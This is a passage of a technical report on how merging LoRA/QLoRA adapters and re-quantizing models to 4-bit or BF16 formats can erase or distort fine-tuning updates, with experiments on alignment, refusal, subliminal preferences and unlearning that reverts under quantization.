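Users of the script disagreed about whether this helps. One found the outputs slightly worse than with the standard merge, but wasn't confident. ChrisHayduk replied that it had given better results with LLaMA 2 7B and 13B. Neither posted scores.

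The user who saw worse outputs also found that the script left a quantization setting in the merged model's configuration file, which can cause loading software to round the model to 4 bits again. If that happened in the user's test, the poor outputs came from requantization and not from the choice of base. Another commenter noticed that the script dropped the bias terms, constants that some models add to a layer's output. Such bugs can change a merged model's behaviour independently of E, and an informal comparison of outputs won't reveal the cause.

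The forum post *Support for Deploying 4-bit Fine-Tuned Model with LoRA on vLLM* describes similar trouble without isolating the cause. A team reports that its reasoning model got worse when it merged an adapter from 4-bit training, but gives no scores and doesn't say which base weights it used. The team then tried serving the adapter separately with vLLM, a program for running models on servers, and found that the answers came from the base model alone. According to a reply, vLLM ignores the adapter if the user passes it through the wrong option for this type of 4-bit base. For an adapter that teaches refusal, that mistake would remove the alignment training without producing an error message.

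### Merging between two stages of alignment

The TRL advice concerned a merge in the middle of training. Developers often train one adapter on example replies and then continue with DPO. One approach is to merge the first adapter into the base and add a new adapter for DPO. The merged model with the new adapter switched off then serves as DPO's frozen reference. In this setup, the choice of base affects what DPO learns as well as what the developer deploys. If the developer merges into W, DPO's starting point and reference both differ from the model that the first stage produced.

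In its documentation for version 0.9.4, Hugging Face notes another drawback: dequantizing and merging leaves an unquantized model, so the developer must either quantize it again for DPO or accept higher memory use. To avoid merging between the stages, Hugging Face suggests loading the first adapter twice on the original 4-bit base, training one copy with DPO and keeping the other fixed as the reference. This needs extra memory about equal to the size of the adapter.

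### What current tools do by default

Many of these tools rely on PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, which merges D into whatever base the user has loaded. The default therefore depends on how the example code loads the base, and most examples load the original weights. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* guide shows how to train a QLoRA adapter on a 4-bit base. Its later example for loading and merging adapters has no quantization setting, so following both examples produces W + D. The guide doesn't mention that the base has changed. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also loads the base without a quantization setting before describing the merge.

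The advice to dequantize first is also less prominent now. In the documentation from around TRL version 1.10, the adapter section of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page covers how to train a new adapter or continue with an existing one, but not which base to merge into.

Smaller tools follow the same pattern. techwithsergiu's *CPU merge* describes a command that merges QLoRA adapters and requires the full-precision base, and it lists conversion to GGUF as a typical next step. PyTorch's torchtune instead saves the dequantized base.

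The mismatch can also arise without a merge. Users who follow the usage instructions for vuhaian's *qlora_27b_53k_phase1_adapter*, a QLoRA adapter for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, load the base model with no quantization setting and attach the adapter to it. The software keeps W and D separate, but the layers still compute (W + D)x.

In *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, a user dequantized a 4-bit model by hand and then got an error from PEFT's merge function, which tried to dequantize the layers again. The user traced the error to having passed in a model that still contained adapter layers.

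An export option labelled "16-bit", such as the one in the fine-tuning library Unsloth, describes the storage format but not the base, and a tool's merging method can change between versions. A developer who still has the adapter can recover the base by subtracting D from a merged matrix. If the result matches the published 16-bit weights, the file is W + D. If each block of 64 weights contains at most sixteen distinct values, apart from small rounding errors from 16-bit storage, the base is a dequantized NF4 one.

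### Refusal and helpfulness in the two merges

No published study appears to compare refusal or helpfulness between models merged into the dequantized weights (W4 + D) and models merged into the original 16-bit weights (W + D). Li and colleagues measure task accuracy on 4-bit bases but don't test refusal. The evidence from practitioners consists of perplexity figures for a different comparison, an unsourced estimate of 1–2%, and conflicting impressions.

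The algebra doesn't show whether the merged model would refuse more or less often. Suppose rounding made a model slightly less likely to refuse, and the adapter learned a stronger push towards refusal to compensate. The original weights don't have the rounding error that the extra push offsets, so W + D might refuse more harmless requests. If rounding had instead made the model more cautious, W + D might comply with more harmful requests.

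A fairly cheap experiment would settle the question for a given model. A researcher would train one adapter with QLoRA on alignment data and then compare three versions:

- the adapter beside its 4-bit base
- W4 + D
- W + D.

The first two should differ only through storage rounding and small numerical effects, so the changes in behaviour between them give a noise floor. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of changing the base. All three need the same system prompt, the same decoding settings and a judge that isn't told which model wrote each reply. The prompts should include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks for rating helpfulness.

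The number of prompts matters more than the cost of training. If 5% of labels change between two versions, about 1,000 prompts are enough to detect a two-point shift in the refusal rate roughly 80% of the time. With 200 prompts, the shift would have to be more than four points to be detected as often.

The researcher should repeat the test with several training seeds, then vary the rank and the number of bits. Training a second adapter on W in each case would allow the repair share to be calculated. If leftover corrections cause the harm to W + D, then W + D should do worst where that share is highest, which is at high rank, at 2 bits, or after a LoftQ start. A loss of the same size at rank 16 and 4 bits, with a low repair share, would suggest another cause.

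## How rounding back to the same grid erases small updates

A developer who trains an adapter on a 4-bit base often wants a 4-bit model at the end. The obvious method is to add D to the dequantized base and round the sum back to the base's 4-bit format. With an ordinary adapter, the result can be so close to the base that the training has almost no effect. A milder version of the problem affects merged models saved in BF16, the 16-bit format that many models use.

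### The half-step threshold

A weight that already lies on the grid stays put unless an update pushes it past the midpoint between its own value and the next one. If w is one stored weight, d is its entry in D, and the scale does not change, then

Q(w + d) = w whenever |d| is less than half a step.

An update below this threshold disappears entirely, while one just above it becomes a full step.

In NF4, the step size depends on where the weight falls on the grid. In a block whose largest weight is 0.05, the smallest positive value is 0.0796 times that maximum, or about 0.004. A zero weight therefore has to change by more than about 0.002, half that step, to round to a new value. An update of 0.0001 is about twenty times too small. The table shows this threshold for a zero weight and for the NF4 versions of three weights from the earlier worked example.

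| Stored weight | Neighbouring values | Smallest update that changes it | Multiple of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0046 and 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 20 |
| 0.0123 | 0.0080 and 0.0169 | 0.0021 | 21 |
| −0.0046 | −0.0092 and 0 | 0.0023 | 23 |
| −0.0348 | −0.0500 and −0.0263 | 0.0043 | 43 |

The largest weight in the block is a special case because it sets the scale. If an update raises it from 0.0500 to 0.0501, the scale also becomes 0.0501 and the weight keeps its full update. Every other weight keeps its old code and grows by 0.2%, whatever its own update was. With double quantization, which stores the scales in 8 bits, rounding may erase even this change.

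An update of 0.0001 per weight can still matter a great deal, because a layer adds up thousands of them. Suppose one output has 4,096 inputs of size 1, and the weights are typically about 0.02 in size. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to those of the inputs, most of the products cancel, and the output is typically about √4,096 × 0.02 = 1.28. If every weight then changes by 0.0001 in the direction that matches its input's sign, the output changes by 0.41, about a third of its typical size. Training finds such coordinated changes. Rounding handles each weight separately, so it can remove all 4,096 changes.

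This argument holds only if the base weights start on the grid. If they lie between grid values, some will already be close to a midpoint, and a tiny update can change which value they round to.

### The threshold in BF16

BF16 is a floating-point format with eight significant binary digits, so its step grows with the size of the number. Its values are 0.000122 apart between 0.0156 and 0.0313, and 0.000244 apart between 0.0313 and 0.0625. The step is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight, so the threshold, which is half a step, is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.2% to 0.4%.

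In BF16, whether an update of 0.0001 is kept or lost depends on the size of the weight. Near 0.02, the update is larger than half a step (0.000061), so it rounds up to a full step of 0.000122. Near 0.05, half a step is 0.000122, so the update rounds to zero. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16, which makes its steps eight times finer at these sizes.

The clearest evidence that BF16 rounding can change behaviour comes from training rather than merging. Singh (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*. Mixed-precision training normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small steps can accumulate. In 9 of the 12 codebases Singh examined, a default or documented recipe stores the trainable weights in BF16 without that copy, so each optimizer step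 has to pass the rounding threshold by itself. In test runs without the 32-bit copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to BF16 weights at every check.

Restoring the 32-bit copy raised one model's success rate on simulated object-handling tasks from 89.0% to 97.7%. At a learning rate ten times lower, where individual steps are smaller, the success rate rose from 5.1% to 80.9%. The training loss barely reflected this difference, since at the lower rate it still fell to 0.25 without the copy, compared with 0.19 with it.

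A LoRA merge should lose less than this, because A and B accumulate all the training steps before the total is rounded into the base weights. The adapter is also less likely to lose updates during training, because B starts at zero and BF16 values are spaced more closely near zero. Singh estimates that adapters stored in BF16 keep nearly all updates as large as the usual learning rates of 0.0002 to 0.0005, but did not measure smaller updates. Most of the risk for a LoRA user therefore comes at the merge, when the finished D is added to the much larger base weights and the result is rounded.

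### Which merges are affected

What matters is whether the base already lies on the grid that the merged weights have to fit.

| Operation | Is the base already on the target grid? |
|---|---|
| Merge D straight into a 4-bit NF4 layer | Yes |
| Requantize W4 + D to the base's own format, with the same blocks | Yes |
| Requantize W4 + D to a different 4-bit format | Generally no |
| Requantize W + D to 4 bits, where W is a 16-bit original | Generally no |
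| Save W + D in BF16 | Yes, if W was released in BF16 |
| Save W4 + D in BF16 | Yes, if the software dequantized W4 into BF16 |

Merging into a 4-bit layer gives the same result as writing out W4 + D and requantizing it with the original settings. Converting the merged model to a GGUF type changes the grid, so many base weights can no longer be stored exactly.

Models released only in MXFP4 or NVFP4 are especially likely to lose small updates. Their base weights already lie on the format's grid, and making a standalone fine-tuned model in the same format requires rounding the merged weights back to that grid.

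This loss of small updates could also explain why Benjamin Marie reported much worse perplexity after loading a merged model in 4 bits. If he used the same NF4 settings as in training, rounding may have removed most of the adapter rather than damaged the merged model. The perplexity would then be close to that of the 4-bit base model before fine-tuning, which is easy to check on the same text.

### What survived in a 120-billion-parameter model

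Sandha and colleagues directly measured how much of an update rounding erases. They trained a rank-32 adapter to improve how NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 model handles long coding tasks, then merged it into two official releases. One is in BF16, and the other stores some weights in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and others in NVFP4. The researchers kept NVIDIA's scales fixed, so the half-step rule applies exactly.

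They define the retained fraction as

‖Q(W + D) − W‖ / ‖D‖,

the size of the change that reaches the stored weights divided by the size of the change that training produced. W here stands for whichever release receives the adapter.

| Part of the model | Kept in the BF16 release | Format in the mixed release | Kept in the mixed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 34% | FP8 | 12% |
| Input matrices of the Mamba layers, which process sequences without attention | 32% | FP8 | 8% |
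| Shared experts, feed-forward blocks that every token passes through | 37% | NVFP4 | 0% |
| All adapted weights | 34% | Mixed | 7% |

Rounding erases more updates when the grid is coarser. FP8 steps are 16 times larger than BF16 steps at similar magnitudes. In NVFP4, neighbouring values are between 1/12 and 1/3 of the block's maximum apart. In the 4-bit experts, 99.9% of the updates were smaller than 0.7% of the threshold for changing a stored code, and no codes changed.

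Even the 34% in BF16 overstates how much of the training survived. The median update was 1.5% of a BF16 step, and 2.6% of the entries in D reached half a step. Those entries were the largest, and rounding moved each by at least a full step, so they account for a third of the norm. The retained fraction measures how far the weights moved, and it can exceed 100% if many updates are just above half a step.

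The stored change also points in a different direction from D. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.24 and 0.28 in BF16, depending on the part of the model. Multiplying the retained fraction by the cosine gives the share of D that survives along its own direction, about 0.34 × 0.26 = 9%. For the FP8 weights, Sandha and colleagues report results from a second adapter, trained for the mixed release. It kept 15% to 18% of its norm, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.14, so only about 2% survived along the trained direction.

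The direction changes because the threshold depends on the base weight, not on how useful the update is. In BF16, an update of a given size can move a small weight but not a large one. Rounding therefore replaces the smooth low-rank change from training with scattered full-step jumps.

The adapter kept a larger share of its norm through merging as it grew. The BF16 adapter kept 7% of its norm when merged after 5 training steps, 9% after 10, 34% after 100, and 38% after 158. The half-step rule predicts this increase. Rounding introduces an error of at most half a grid step, so an update many grid steps long is almost fully preserved.

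These figures come from a deliberately small update. Sandha and colleagues wanted to change a few behaviours without affecting others, so they made a single pass over 3,767 training examples with a peak learning rate of 0.0000006. The LoRA recipes in Singh's audit use rates several hundred times higher. The norm of D was about 0.009% of the norm of the weights it modified. An ordinary adapter's update would have a much larger norm and lose a smaller share of it in BF16.

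### Did the lost norm cost the model its new behaviour?

Sandha and colleagues compared a plain LoRA adapter with one that took the rounding into account during training, using the same examples in the same order. Both kept 34% of their norm in BF16, with the same cosine. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model completes by issuing computer commands, the merged plain adapter scored 63.5%, while the untouched base scored 63.3% in the same set-up. The rounding-aware model scored 69.1%.

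The result fits the idea that merging erased the plain adapter's gain, but the comparison has no score for that adapter before merging, so the gain is an assumption. The plain run also differed in that its training did not imitate the 8-bit rounding that the serving software applies inside the attention layers. In development runs on a smaller model, leaving out that imitation removed more than half of an adapter's gain. Some of the difference between 63.5% and 69.1% may therefore come from the serving software rather than the stored weights.

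Some of the plain adapter's effect may also have survived. A judge model read the transcripts of 58 tasks and found that the base repeated a step that had already failed in 45% of them, compared with 38% for the merged plain adapter and 37% for the rounding-aware model. The base and plain adapter ranges across individual runs overlap slightly, but among the attempts that passed, every run of the plain adapter repeated steps less often than every run of the base.

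Keeping the adapter separate doesn't always avoid BF16 rounding. If the serving software rounds the base layer's output to BF16 before adding the adapter's contribution, a contribution that is too small relative to that output can be rounded away, just as a small weight update can. On the smaller development model, this left the adapter at 0.4 to 0.5 times its intended strength.

### The merge that returns the base

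Li and colleagues tested larger, more conventional adapters on models released in 4-bit formats. They trained for up to three passes at a learning rate of 0.00005, then merged each adapter and requantized the result to the original format with plain rounding. The table shows accuracy on Banking77, a test where models sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The last column gives the share of the fine-tuning gain that remained after the merge.

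| Model and format | Base | Adapter kept separate | After requantized merge | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NVFP4 | 49.2% | 93.0% | 55.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B, NVFP4 | 69.6% | 92.8% | 69.5% | None |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | 73.9% | 91.7% | 90.9% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | 60.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 94% |

The Llama model lost almost all of its gain over its base model, and the Qwen model lost all of it. On two other classification tasks, the NVFP4 models kept between 15% and 24% of their gains, while the MXFP4 models kept at least 86%.

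A better quantizer would seem to be the natural fix, but Li and colleagues show why it can make matters worse. Suppose a quantizer searches for the 4-bit block V that comes closest to W4 + D. The original block W4 is one of the candidates, and its error is exactly ‖D‖. Any other candidate has an error of at least

‖V − W4‖ − ‖D‖.

So when the update is small enough that ‖D‖ is less than half the distance from W4 to the nearest other block, W4 is the best choice, and the most accurate 4-bit copy of the fine-tuned model is the model before fine-tuning.

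This condition applies to a whole block, so checking each weight separately isn't quite enough. Suppose two weights are stored as 4 and 1, with updates of −0.475 and −0.2375. With the scale fixed, both updates are below their thresholds. But if the quantizer can also halve the scale, it can store 3 and 0.75, which are slightly closer to the updated weights than 4 and 1 are. This only works because the updates are at 95% of their thresholds. In a sample of matrices from the Llama model, the median update was about 2% of its threshold.

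Li and colleagues also checked the argument on 140,000 blocks of the Llama model, using an adapter trained with rounding taken into account. For 99.4% of these blocks, the original block was the best available 4-bit approximation. Replacing plain rounding with AWQ, or with a search for the scale that minimizes squared error, did not improve the Llama model's Banking77 score.

### Why some merges kept the update

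The MXFP4 models kept most of their gains because plain rounding changed their scales. An MXFP4 scale has to be a power of two, and the rule in these tests rounds it up. For example, a block with a scale of 1 can hold weights up to 6. If its largest weight is 6 and the update raises it to 6.001, the weight no longer fits, so the rule doubles the scale. Every weight in the block is then rounded to a grid with steps twice as large.

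Updates for the whole gpt-oss-120B model changed the scale in 30.2% of blocks. Li and colleagues used 1,000 test examples to check whether those blocks explained the result, applying the merge to one group of blocks at a time.

| Weights used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 74.6% |
| Adapter kept separate | 92.6% |
| Requantized merge, all blocks | 89.4% |
| Requantized merge, only blocks whose scale changed | 89.6% |
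| Requantized merge, only blocks whose scale stayed the same | 74.7% |

The entire surviving gain comes from the blocks whose scales changed. Requantizing the base model without an adapter changed nothing, so the adapter must have caused the scale changes.

A coarser grid may preserve a tiny update because doubling the scale creates ties. In the example above, a weight of 1.5 used to have its own grid value, but now it lies exactly halfway between 1 and 2, so even a tiny update determines which way it rounds. Li and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits one of their measurements. The change in the stored weights was nearly perpendicular to D, with an overall cosine of only 0.017, yet it was so large that its component along D was bigger than D itself. Most of the change was a by-product of rounding that the model could tolerate.

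This shows the limits of judging a merge by its cosine. The Nemotron merge in BF16 had a much higher cosine, 0.26, but kept only about 9% of D along D's direction. The gpt-oss merge kept more than 100% by that measure, and most of its accuracy.

Plain rounding worked on these models because it didn't find the closest 4-bit approximation. When Li and colleagues instead searched for the 4-bit values with the smallest squared error on the same gpt-oss model, Banking77 accuracy after merging fell to 74.4%, compared with 73.9% for the base model. Testing both methods on one model also helps separate the effect of the rounding rule from that of the model, since the MXFP4 and NVFP4 models differ in size and architecture as well as format.

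GPTQ was the other exception. In one Llama run, it scored 91.5% on Banking77 after merging, compared with 94.0% for the separate adapter, and kept 94% of the gain. Because GPTQ passes each column's rounding error to later columns, updates too small to survive individually can build up until one crosses a midpoint. In models with many experts, though, some experts may receive too little of the sample text for this to work well.

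In the sampled Llama matrices, plain rounding moved the stored weights by only about 1% of the norm of D, yet the merged model kept 15% of its Banking77 gain. Li and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy. They also found that requantizing the NVFP4 base under other rounding rules, with no adapter, changed its accuracy by up to 5.7 points. Rules that only round the codes should leave an on-grid base unchanged, so the team's software may have been changing the scales as well. The evidence that rounding erases nearly all of the update is strong for these NVFP4 models, but exactly how much survives is uncertain.

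NF4 should behave more like NVFP4 than MXFP4. Its scale closely follows the block's largest weight, so a small update shifts the grid slightly instead of doubling the step size. Neither paper tests this prediction with accuracy measurements on NF4.

### What this means for alignment updates

Neither Li and colleagues nor Sandha and colleagues measured refusal. But the half-step rule applies whatever an adapter was trained to do, so an alignment adapter with updates of the same size should lose a similar share of its weight changes. The effect on behaviour is harder to predict, as the gap between weights and accuracy in the Llama results shows.

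If the merge erases the adapter, the model returns to its base behaviour, so the effect on refusal depends on the base. A pretrained model that learned to refuse only through the adapter would lose most of its refusals, along with much of the helpfulness it gained from the same training. If the base was a cautious chat model and the adapter was meant to reduce over-refusal, the merged model would start declining harmless requests again. An adapter that removed safety training would also lose its effect.

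Ordinary quality checks could easily miss this. The merged model is close to an intact base, so it loads normally, writes fluently and may score about as well as the base on general benchmarks. To catch the problem, the developer has to test for the behaviour the adapter was supposed to add.

Rounding is more likely to erase an update that is small relative to the grid spacing. Updates from ordinary adapters can be far too small to survive on a 4-bit grid. The median update in Li and colleagues' sample was 0.018 of its NVFP4 threshold, and 99.9% of the updates to Nemotron's shared experts were below 0.007 of theirs. For a weight half as large as the maximum in its block, an NVFP4 step is roughly 40 to 85 times a BF16 step. By that rough conversion, Li and colleagues' median update would be close to the BF16 threshold, and most of the adapter's norm should survive a BF16 merge.

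So rounding W4 + D back to W4's 4-bit format is a risk for adapters of normal size, while saving the merge in BF16 is mainly a risk for unusually small ones. Alignment updates can be either size. Teaching a pretrained model to follow instructions usually takes a large change, but a final round of DPO often uses a much lower learning rate, and a patch for one specific failure may be kept small on purpose. A higher rank doesn't necessarily help, because the threshold applies to each entry of D rather than to its total norm.

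A developer can check for erasure by comparing the stored codes and scales before and after the merge, without running any prompts. If almost none have changed, rounding has erased the adapter's update. If many have changed, the developer still needs to test the merged model, because the comparison can't show whether the right behaviour survived, as the gpt-oss results demonstrate.

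## Quantizing a fine-tuned model that was stored in 16 bits

For many fine-tuned models, the developer merges D into the original 16-bit weights, and someone later quantizes the result to 4 bits. The original weights don't lie on the 4-bit grid, so the half-step threshold no longer determines which parts of D survive quantization.

### Why the average update survives

Suppose the grid values near a weight are a step h apart. All the weights within half a step of a grid value round to it, so each grid value has a rounding interval of width h. A positive update d, smaller than h, changes the stored value only if the weight lies within d of the top of its interval. If the weight is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the probability of that is

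d / h.

A weight that crosses moves up by a full step, and the others don't move at all. The average change is therefore

(d / h) × h = d.

Negative updates work the same way in the other direction. Most weights round to the same value they would have without the update, but the average change over many weights equals the update made in training.

With an update of 0.0001 and a quantization step of 0.004, one weight in forty changes its code, and that weight moves by forty times the update. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 inputs of size 1, an update of 0.0001 per weight, matched to the signs of the inputs, changed the output by 0.41. After rounding, about 102 of the weights move by 0.004 each, and the output still changes by about 0.41.

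The price is noise, because it is a matter of luck which weights lie close to a midpoint. For a single weight, the change has a standard deviation of

√(d(h − d)) ≈ 0.00062,

about six times the update itself. Much of this cancels when the layer adds up its products, which leaves noise of about 0.04 in the output. The trained change of 0.41 stands out clearly against that. For an input whose signs have nothing to do with the update, D would have changed the output by only about 0.006, but the noise is still 0.04. So rounding also disturbs inputs that the update would have left almost alone. The disturbance is modest compared with the rounding error of the base, which is about 0.07 in this layer with or without an adapter.

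The smaller the update, the larger the noise is relative to it. Halving d halves the trained change but reduces the noise by only about 30%, so a small enough update is lost in the noise.

### Three assumptions

The derivation assumes a fixed scale. In the earlier block, whose largest weight grew from 0.0500 to 0.0501, every midpoint moves outwards by 0.2%. For the midpoints furthest from zero, that is almost 0.0001, as much as the update. Some weights then change codes because the block's largest weight was updated, rather than because of their own updates. This mostly adds noise, except where an MXFP4 scale doubles.

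It also assumes even spacing. The gaps between NF4's values widen away from zero, so a positive update raises positive weights by slightly more than d and negative weights by slightly less. These differences should nearly cancel if the weights are roughly symmetric around zero.

Finally, a weight's position in its interval must be unrelated to its update. This fails completely for W4, whose weights all sit exactly on grid values. It may fail slightly when a QLoRA adapter is added to the original weights. In the earlier example, rounding moved 0.012 up to 0.0143, so a full correction would be −0.0023. Adding this to the original 0.012 gives 0.0097, which is past the midpoint and rounds to 0.0071. Corrections for rounding error push weights away from their old grid values, so the weights change codes more often than the d / h estimate.

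### A preference that two quantizers moved in opposite directions

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) measured how much of an update survives on an off-grid base. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. They prompted a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on 7,500 of these lists and merged the adapters into the 16-bit base. Finally, they asked the merged models for their favourite animal in 50 different ways and recorded the probability that the answer began with "panda".

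They quantized the models to 4 bits with NF4 and with HQQ (half-quadratic quantization), neither of which needs sample text. Both methods used groups of 64 weights and left the output layer in 16 bits, and their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. The table gives the probability of "panda" separately for two training seeds. For the controls, which were trained on number lists from a teacher with no preference, it gives averages.

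| Model | 16 bits | HQQ, 4 bits | NF4, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 17.3% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Trained on number lists | 53.1%, 55.8% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 27.9%, 29.5% |
| Trained on text that mentions pandas | 50.8%, 51.2% | 50.0%, 51.6% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

For the models trained on number lists, HQQ widened the gap over the controls to 1.2–1.3 times its 16-bit size, while NF4 shrank it to 0.3 times that size. At 8 bits, HQQ changed the gap by at most 10%.

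Losing the update can't explain this. Masud and Shefa also quantized the base model and subtracted it from the quantized fine-tuned model. The component of the difference along D was 99.8% of D's length for HQQ and 99.4% for NF4, as the derivation predicts. The update was also not especially large. Its norm of about 5.7, spread over roughly 6.5 billion weights, comes to about 0.00007 per weight.

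The cause seems to be the rounding error in the rest of the model. To test this, Masud and Shefa added HQQ's 4-bit errors, this time including the output layer's, to the 16-bit weights, first in their original arrangement. This reproduced HQQ's result, with a gap 1.3 to 1.4 times its 16-bit size. They then shuffled the errors within each group of 64, which changes their positions but not their sizes. Across four shuffles, the gap ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its 16-bit size. In the two most extreme shuffles, the controls moved by less than two points. Random noise of the same overall size lowered the preference in all three draws, by 1 to 22 points.

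Another test quantized only the output layer, which training had not changed, to 3 bits. This barely affected the base model's answers, but it lowered the probability of "panda" to 41% or 42% in the models with the preference. A learned behaviour can therefore depend on the precision of weights that the adapter didn't change.

The models trained on text that mentions pandas were much steadier. Under the two quantizers in the table, their gap stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its 16-bit size, and under the shuffles it ranged from 0.64 to 1.02. Masud and Shefa stopped this training after 9 steps, compared with 342 for the number lists, so that the preferences would start out equally strong, and the weights therefore changed less. If fragility depended only on the size of an update relative to the quantization step, these models should have been more fragile than those trained on number lists.

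The second kind of training is closer to ordinary alignment training, because both show the model the behaviour it should learn. The experiment is good evidence that D can survive while behaviour changes, but it covers only one harmless preference in one model, with two seeds, so it is weak evidence about how often that happens.

### Unlearning that comes undone at 4 bits

A more worrying case is unlearning, fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, made them unlearn that text, and then quantized them. Unlearning studies like this one mostly update the weights directly rather than through an adapter, but rounding affects both kinds of change in the same way.

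The team used two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, and negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of DPO, treats that text as a rejected reply. The team ran each method alone and with either of two safeguards for other knowledge. One safeguard keeps training the model on text it should retain, and the other keeps its predictions on that text close to the original model's.

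In one test, the model was given the start of a passage from the novels and had to continue it. The table shows how much its continuation overlapped with the real text, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
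| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions close | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, training on retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, keeping predictions close | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average across their tests, models unlearned with a safeguard kept 21% of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Such percentages depend on the score used as the reference. By their calculation, the second gradient-ascent model kept about 89% after quantization, which is its score of 75.6 divided by 85.3, the quantized model's score before unlearning. Dividing by the original 99.8 instead gives 76%.

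The control model, which was never trained on the novels, still scored low at 4 bits, so quantization doesn't produce the text by itself. The score of the model trained with gradient ascent alone stayed at zero, but only because that training had ruined the model, which scored zero on retained knowledge too.

AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to quantize, did little better than plain rounding. On the news articles, one gradient-ascent model scored 27.1 before quantization for knowledge it should have forgotten. The score rose to 50.9 with plain rounding, 49.8 with AWQ and 49.3 with GPTQ.

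Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, repeated one of the news experiments. In 16 bits, their gradient-ascent model had lost almost all the knowledge it was supposed to keep, with its score falling from 53.9 to 0.7. At 4 bits that score rose to 49.0, while the score for the knowledge it was supposed to forget rose from 24.3 to 49.5. The original model at 4 bits scored 47.7 on the knowledge to be kept and 54.4 on the knowledge to be forgotten.

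### Shared grid values or a fragile solution?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small size of the updates. Unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with the 0.0003 originally used to train Llama 3 8B, and the safeguards discourage large changes. Most weights therefore round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning, so the two quantized models are nearly the same. At 8 bits, the intervals are sixteen times narrower, so quantization preserves more of the update.

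Measurements by Mishra and Mehreen support the premise. Unlearning changed the weights by 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them unchanged. More than 99.9% had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning, but this figure depends on using one grid for a whole matrix or for the entire model. The model-wide grid had a step of about 0.27, far coarser than the grids of quantizers that work in small blocks. With a step of 0.004, the formula d / h gives 0.7% of weights changing their 4-bit value, or about 50 million in a model with 7 billion weights.

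Even so, the update can survive when most quantized values are shared. In the worked example, 97.5% of the weights keep their codes and the average update survives in full. Zhang and colleagues argue that a weight has to change by more than the step to affect the quantized model, but a smaller change can be enough for a weight that starts between grid values. Masud and Shefa's update was of a similar order of magnitude, and almost all of it survived. Unless the unlearned models badly violated the assumptions, most of the unlearning update was probably still present at 4 bits, along with a lot of noise.

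Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation. If rounding moves the weights by Δ, the unlearning loss changes by approximately

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H describes its curvature. A solution with high curvature is called a sharp minimum, and moving a short distance from it raises the loss steeply. Wang and colleagues plotted the losses around a model that had unlearned the news articles, moving its weights in two random directions. The loss that measures forgetting rose much more steeply than the loss on retained text.

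The plot uses random directions, which are unrelated to the quantization grid, so it suggests that the forgetting was fragile in itself. With a quantization step of 0.004, rounding typically shifts each weight by about 0.0012, some forty times the average change from unlearning. A shift that large could easily move the model out of the narrow region where it suppresses the text.

The quantized unlearned models end up close to the quantized original, which seems to favour the explanation based on shared values. For example, one quantized NPO model scored 34.1 for copying the news articles, 53.7 for forgotten knowledge and 48.8 for retained knowledge, compared with 34.2, 54.4 and 48.2 for the original at 4 bits. A fragile solution could fail in many ways, and sharpness alone doesn't explain why it would turn back into the original model.

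But two models with similar weights also have similar rounding errors. Masud and Shefa found a cosine similarity of 0.88 between the errors of the base and fine-tuned models under HQQ, and 0.96 under NF4. If the shared error cancels the effect of unlearning, the models will behave alike even though the update is still there. The second explanation is therefore compatible with the first and covers a case that the first does not.

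The remedies don't show which explanation is right, because each might work either by finding a flatter minimum or by producing updates that cross rounding midpoints. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning, which cut one gradient-ascent model's 4-bit copying score on the novels from 75.6 to 6.2 but also cut its score for retained knowledge from 51.3 to 32.2. Zhang and colleagues reduced the same copying score to 16.4 by using a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model. Wang and colleagues' baseline figures are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so they don't count as another replication of the original finding.

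To find out why quantization can bring back text a model was trained to forget, a researcher could add the original model's rounding error to the unlearned model's 16-bit weights. The result would contain the whole unlearning update and a realistic error. If the forgotten text returns, the error caused it. If the text returns only after ordinary quantization, rounding must have damaged the update. No published study appears to have run this test.

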